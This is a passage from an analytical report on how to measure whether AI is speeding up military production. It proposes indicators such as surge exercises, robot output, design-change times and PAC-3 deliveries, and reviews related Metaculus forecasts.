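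Converted civilian plants would be harder to spot. *State of War, State of Mind* argues that mobilisation this century will look different from the industrial models of the mid-to-late twentieth century, partly because some technologies have both civilian and military uses. It also argues that US intelligence and security agencies aren't well placed to detect the change. A Chinese drone factory, for example, could switch to military orders without a new building, permit or power line.

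Secrecy also makes a missing sign weaker evidence that compression isn't happening. Take the sign that occurs in 60% of real cases and 20% of others, and suppose observers notice it 80% of the time in the United States but only 20% of the time in China. Starting from 10%, failing to see it lowers the probability of real compression to 6.4% in the United States and 9.2% in China. Someone who only counted visible signs would probably conclude that the United States was ahead, because it publishes more.

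An observed sign has a ratio of 3 in either country, as long as secrecy is equally strict whether the breakthrough is real or false. But a government might well hide a real breakthrough more carefully and advertise a false one. A plant tour that Chinese officials arranged for journalists should therefore get a lower ratio than a building that a satellite photographed by chance.

### The maximum rate of an unhurried plant

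A missile plant with orders for 200 a month has no reason to make 400, and its owner may not know whether it could. Peacetime output could stay flat for years while AI greatly increased how much the plant could make in an emergency. This is a serious weakness in most of the measures above, because many record only output that buyers have ordered.

A government could test the maximum directly with a surge exercise, in which it pays a plant to produce as fast as it safely can for a limited period. The exercise has to outlast the plant's stock of spare parts to show whether suppliers can keep up. Suppose a plant normally makes 200 missiles a month and holds 600 spare sets of parts. It could make 300 a month for six months by using up its stock, even if suppliers produced nothing extra. An eight-week exercise would test only final assembly. Inspectors should count the parts at the start and the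 end, and include the slowest suppliers in the exercise.

Repeating the exercise every year or two would be more informative than doing it once. If accepted output rose from 260 to 400 a month between exercises, with the same machines, shifts and parts stocks, better software and organisation would be likely causes. The government would have to pay for overtime and buy the extra missiles, and might want to keep the results secret from rivals.

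Civilian products are a cheaper substitute, because their makers already have a commercial reason to expand quickly. Four-legged robots are a good choice. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 81,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every ten months. They trust this trend more than the one for humanoids, because customers already use four-legged robots for inspection and security. Judging by past demand shocks, a surge in orders could shorten the doubling time to five to eight months. A doubling time under five months, sustained for at least a year, would justify looking for an AI effect.

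Chinese companies make many of these robots, so the substitute works best in China, where military plants are most secret. It leaves out explosives, military qualification and the small number of approved suppliers. Fast growth in robot dog production would show that general manufacturing had become quicker, but a missile plant might still have to wait for its ovens.

### Judging stronger AI from today's

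Several years of flat readings could be falsely reassuring, because a future AI system may affect factories far more than current AI does. But waiting for stronger AI before measuring anything would be worse, because observers would have no baseline.

The best response is to repeat the same task with each new generation of AI and record how the effect changes, as Anthropic did on a small scale with its robot dog. Suppose a standard change to a missile part takes 270 days, with 40 spent on design and 230 on everything else.

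| AI generation | Design days | Other days, physical steps unaffected | Total | Other days, physical steps improving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 230 | 270 | 230 | 270 |
| Earlier model | 10 | 230 | 240 | 205 | 215 |
| Later model | 2 | 230 | 232 | 160 | 162 |

If only design gets faster, the later model saves eight more days, and even a perfect model could save only two more after that. If the other 230 days also shrink, and shrink faster with each generation, the observer should expect larger savings from stronger AI. The trend in the time after design therefore matters more than the trend in design time, even though design time will get more press coverage.

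Repeated tests can't rule out a sudden jump. AI that controls robots as well as people control their hands might make it possible to automate hundreds of factory tasks at once, after years in which the time to produce an accepted part barely changed. Set-up time on unfamiliar parts is probably the best early measure of that ability, because researchers can test it within weeks of a model's release. A new factory takes years to build, and the AI its planners used will be out of date before it reaches full output.

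### When the measure becomes a target

A measure tends to stop being useful once people have to meet it as a target (Goodhart's law). If a defence ministry rewarded short design-to-first-article times, contractors could delay finalising the requirement until most of the design was ready. If it rewarded deliveries, inspectors would be under pressure to accept worse missiles.

Keeping the targets secret would reduce this, but outsiders could then no longer check the results. Pairing each measure of speed with one of quality and one of delivered quantity is better. Suppose a plant raises its accepted missile deliveries from 200 a month to 260, while the share with serious defects rises from 2% to 10%. Monthly deliveries of missiles without serious defects have risen from 196 to 234, a gain of 19% instead of 30%. The defects may take a year or more to show up, so the first estimate of any improvement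 should remain provisional.

Contractors can also meet targets for speed, quality and quantity together by delivering an easy version on time and postponing the difficult one. Auditors can catch this by comparing each delivery with the original requirement, taking apart randomly chosen units, and checking randomly chosen dates against original records. They can also check measures that contractors aren't rewarded for, such as serial numbers or electricity use.

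### A proposed list

A useful list of indicators has to be short enough to maintain. The eight here cover design, testing, robots and production, and analysts can follow two of them in China using public or commercial data. All the thresholds are proposals that need testing against past programmes.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Baseline | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from an agreed change to an accepted production unit | programme offices | quarterly | similar changes over the past three years | median falls by half, with the same tests |
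| Physical tests per approved design | test offices and contractors | yearly | similar earlier designs | falls by half, with no rise in serious defects over two years |
| Robot set-up time for an unfamiliar part | independent trials | each major AI generation | the first trial | 99% success at a worker's speed within a week |
| World output of precision reducers | manufacturers and trade data | yearly | double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, from Denain and Rivière | quadruples by 2028 |
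| Doubling time of four-legged robot output | manufacturers and industry counts | yearly | ten months | under five months for a year |
| Labour hours for the 100th unit | manufacturers, with an outside audit | once per product | a similar product made without the AI | 40% lower |
| Accepted PAC-3 MSE interceptors | company and Pentagon figures | quarterly | growth of 1.2 times a year before the current expansion | more than 2.6 times in a year |
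| Accepted output in a surge exercise | the government | every one or two years | the first exercise | 50% higher with the same plant, shifts and parts stocks |

The interceptor threshold is the earlier growth factor of 1.2 multiplied by 2.2, the top of Denain and Rivière's range for comparable demand shocks. Quadrupling by 2028 would put reducer suppliers two years ahead of the baseline, but a surge in demand could cause that without AI.

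With eight indicators, some will cross their thresholds by chance. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 34%, and the chance of two or more is about 6%. A sensible rule would be to investigate any crossing, but issue a warning only when two indicators with different likely causes have crossed and the next reading confirms both. Waiting for confirmation would delay the warning, perhaps by a year for the annual measures. A government that feared a surprise more than a false alarm could act on the first reading, for example by ordering parts with long lead times.

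### Forecasts already under way

Epoch AI released a set of robotics questions in April 2026 with Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and later see how accurate they were. The Metaculus user exmateriae announced the series in *Questions by exmateriae*. That user's robotics questions, which probably belong to the series, had these forecasts in mid-October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
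|---|---|---|
| When can robots on sale build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When can robots on sale build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| Will a military deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a war zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 |
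| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million uncrewed ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese manufacturers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

With so few forecasters, one or two people can noticeably move an estimate. The forecasts also aren't independent, because one impressive demonstration could lead forecasters to move up their dates for furniture, computers and houses together. Still, the forecasts give dates to compare with actual progress. If robots assembled furniture reliably in 2027, two years earlier than forecast, the forecasts for harder factory work would be worth revisiting.

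The question about ground vehicles tests ordinary wartime growth. According to the notes beside it, Ukraine's number was 15,000 in 2025 and is expected to be 30,000 in 2026. If that number kept doubling every year, it would reach 480,000 in 2030, and the two sides together would reach a million if Russia deployed slightly more than Ukraine. Reaching a million by 2028 would be much stronger evidence that something new had sped up production.

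Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* asks how US employment in those jobs will change relative to 2025. Its forecasters mention that military funding could speed up robotics, while labour costs and unions could slow its adoption. Employment will probably change late, and a recession could lower it even without robots.

None of these questions covers how many missiles a company will deliver or how long an accepted design change will take. A question about PAC-3 MSE deliveries in 2028 would be easy to settle if Lockheed Martin keeps publishing its annual total. Forecasters could start forecasting them now, while the company is still expanding the production line.
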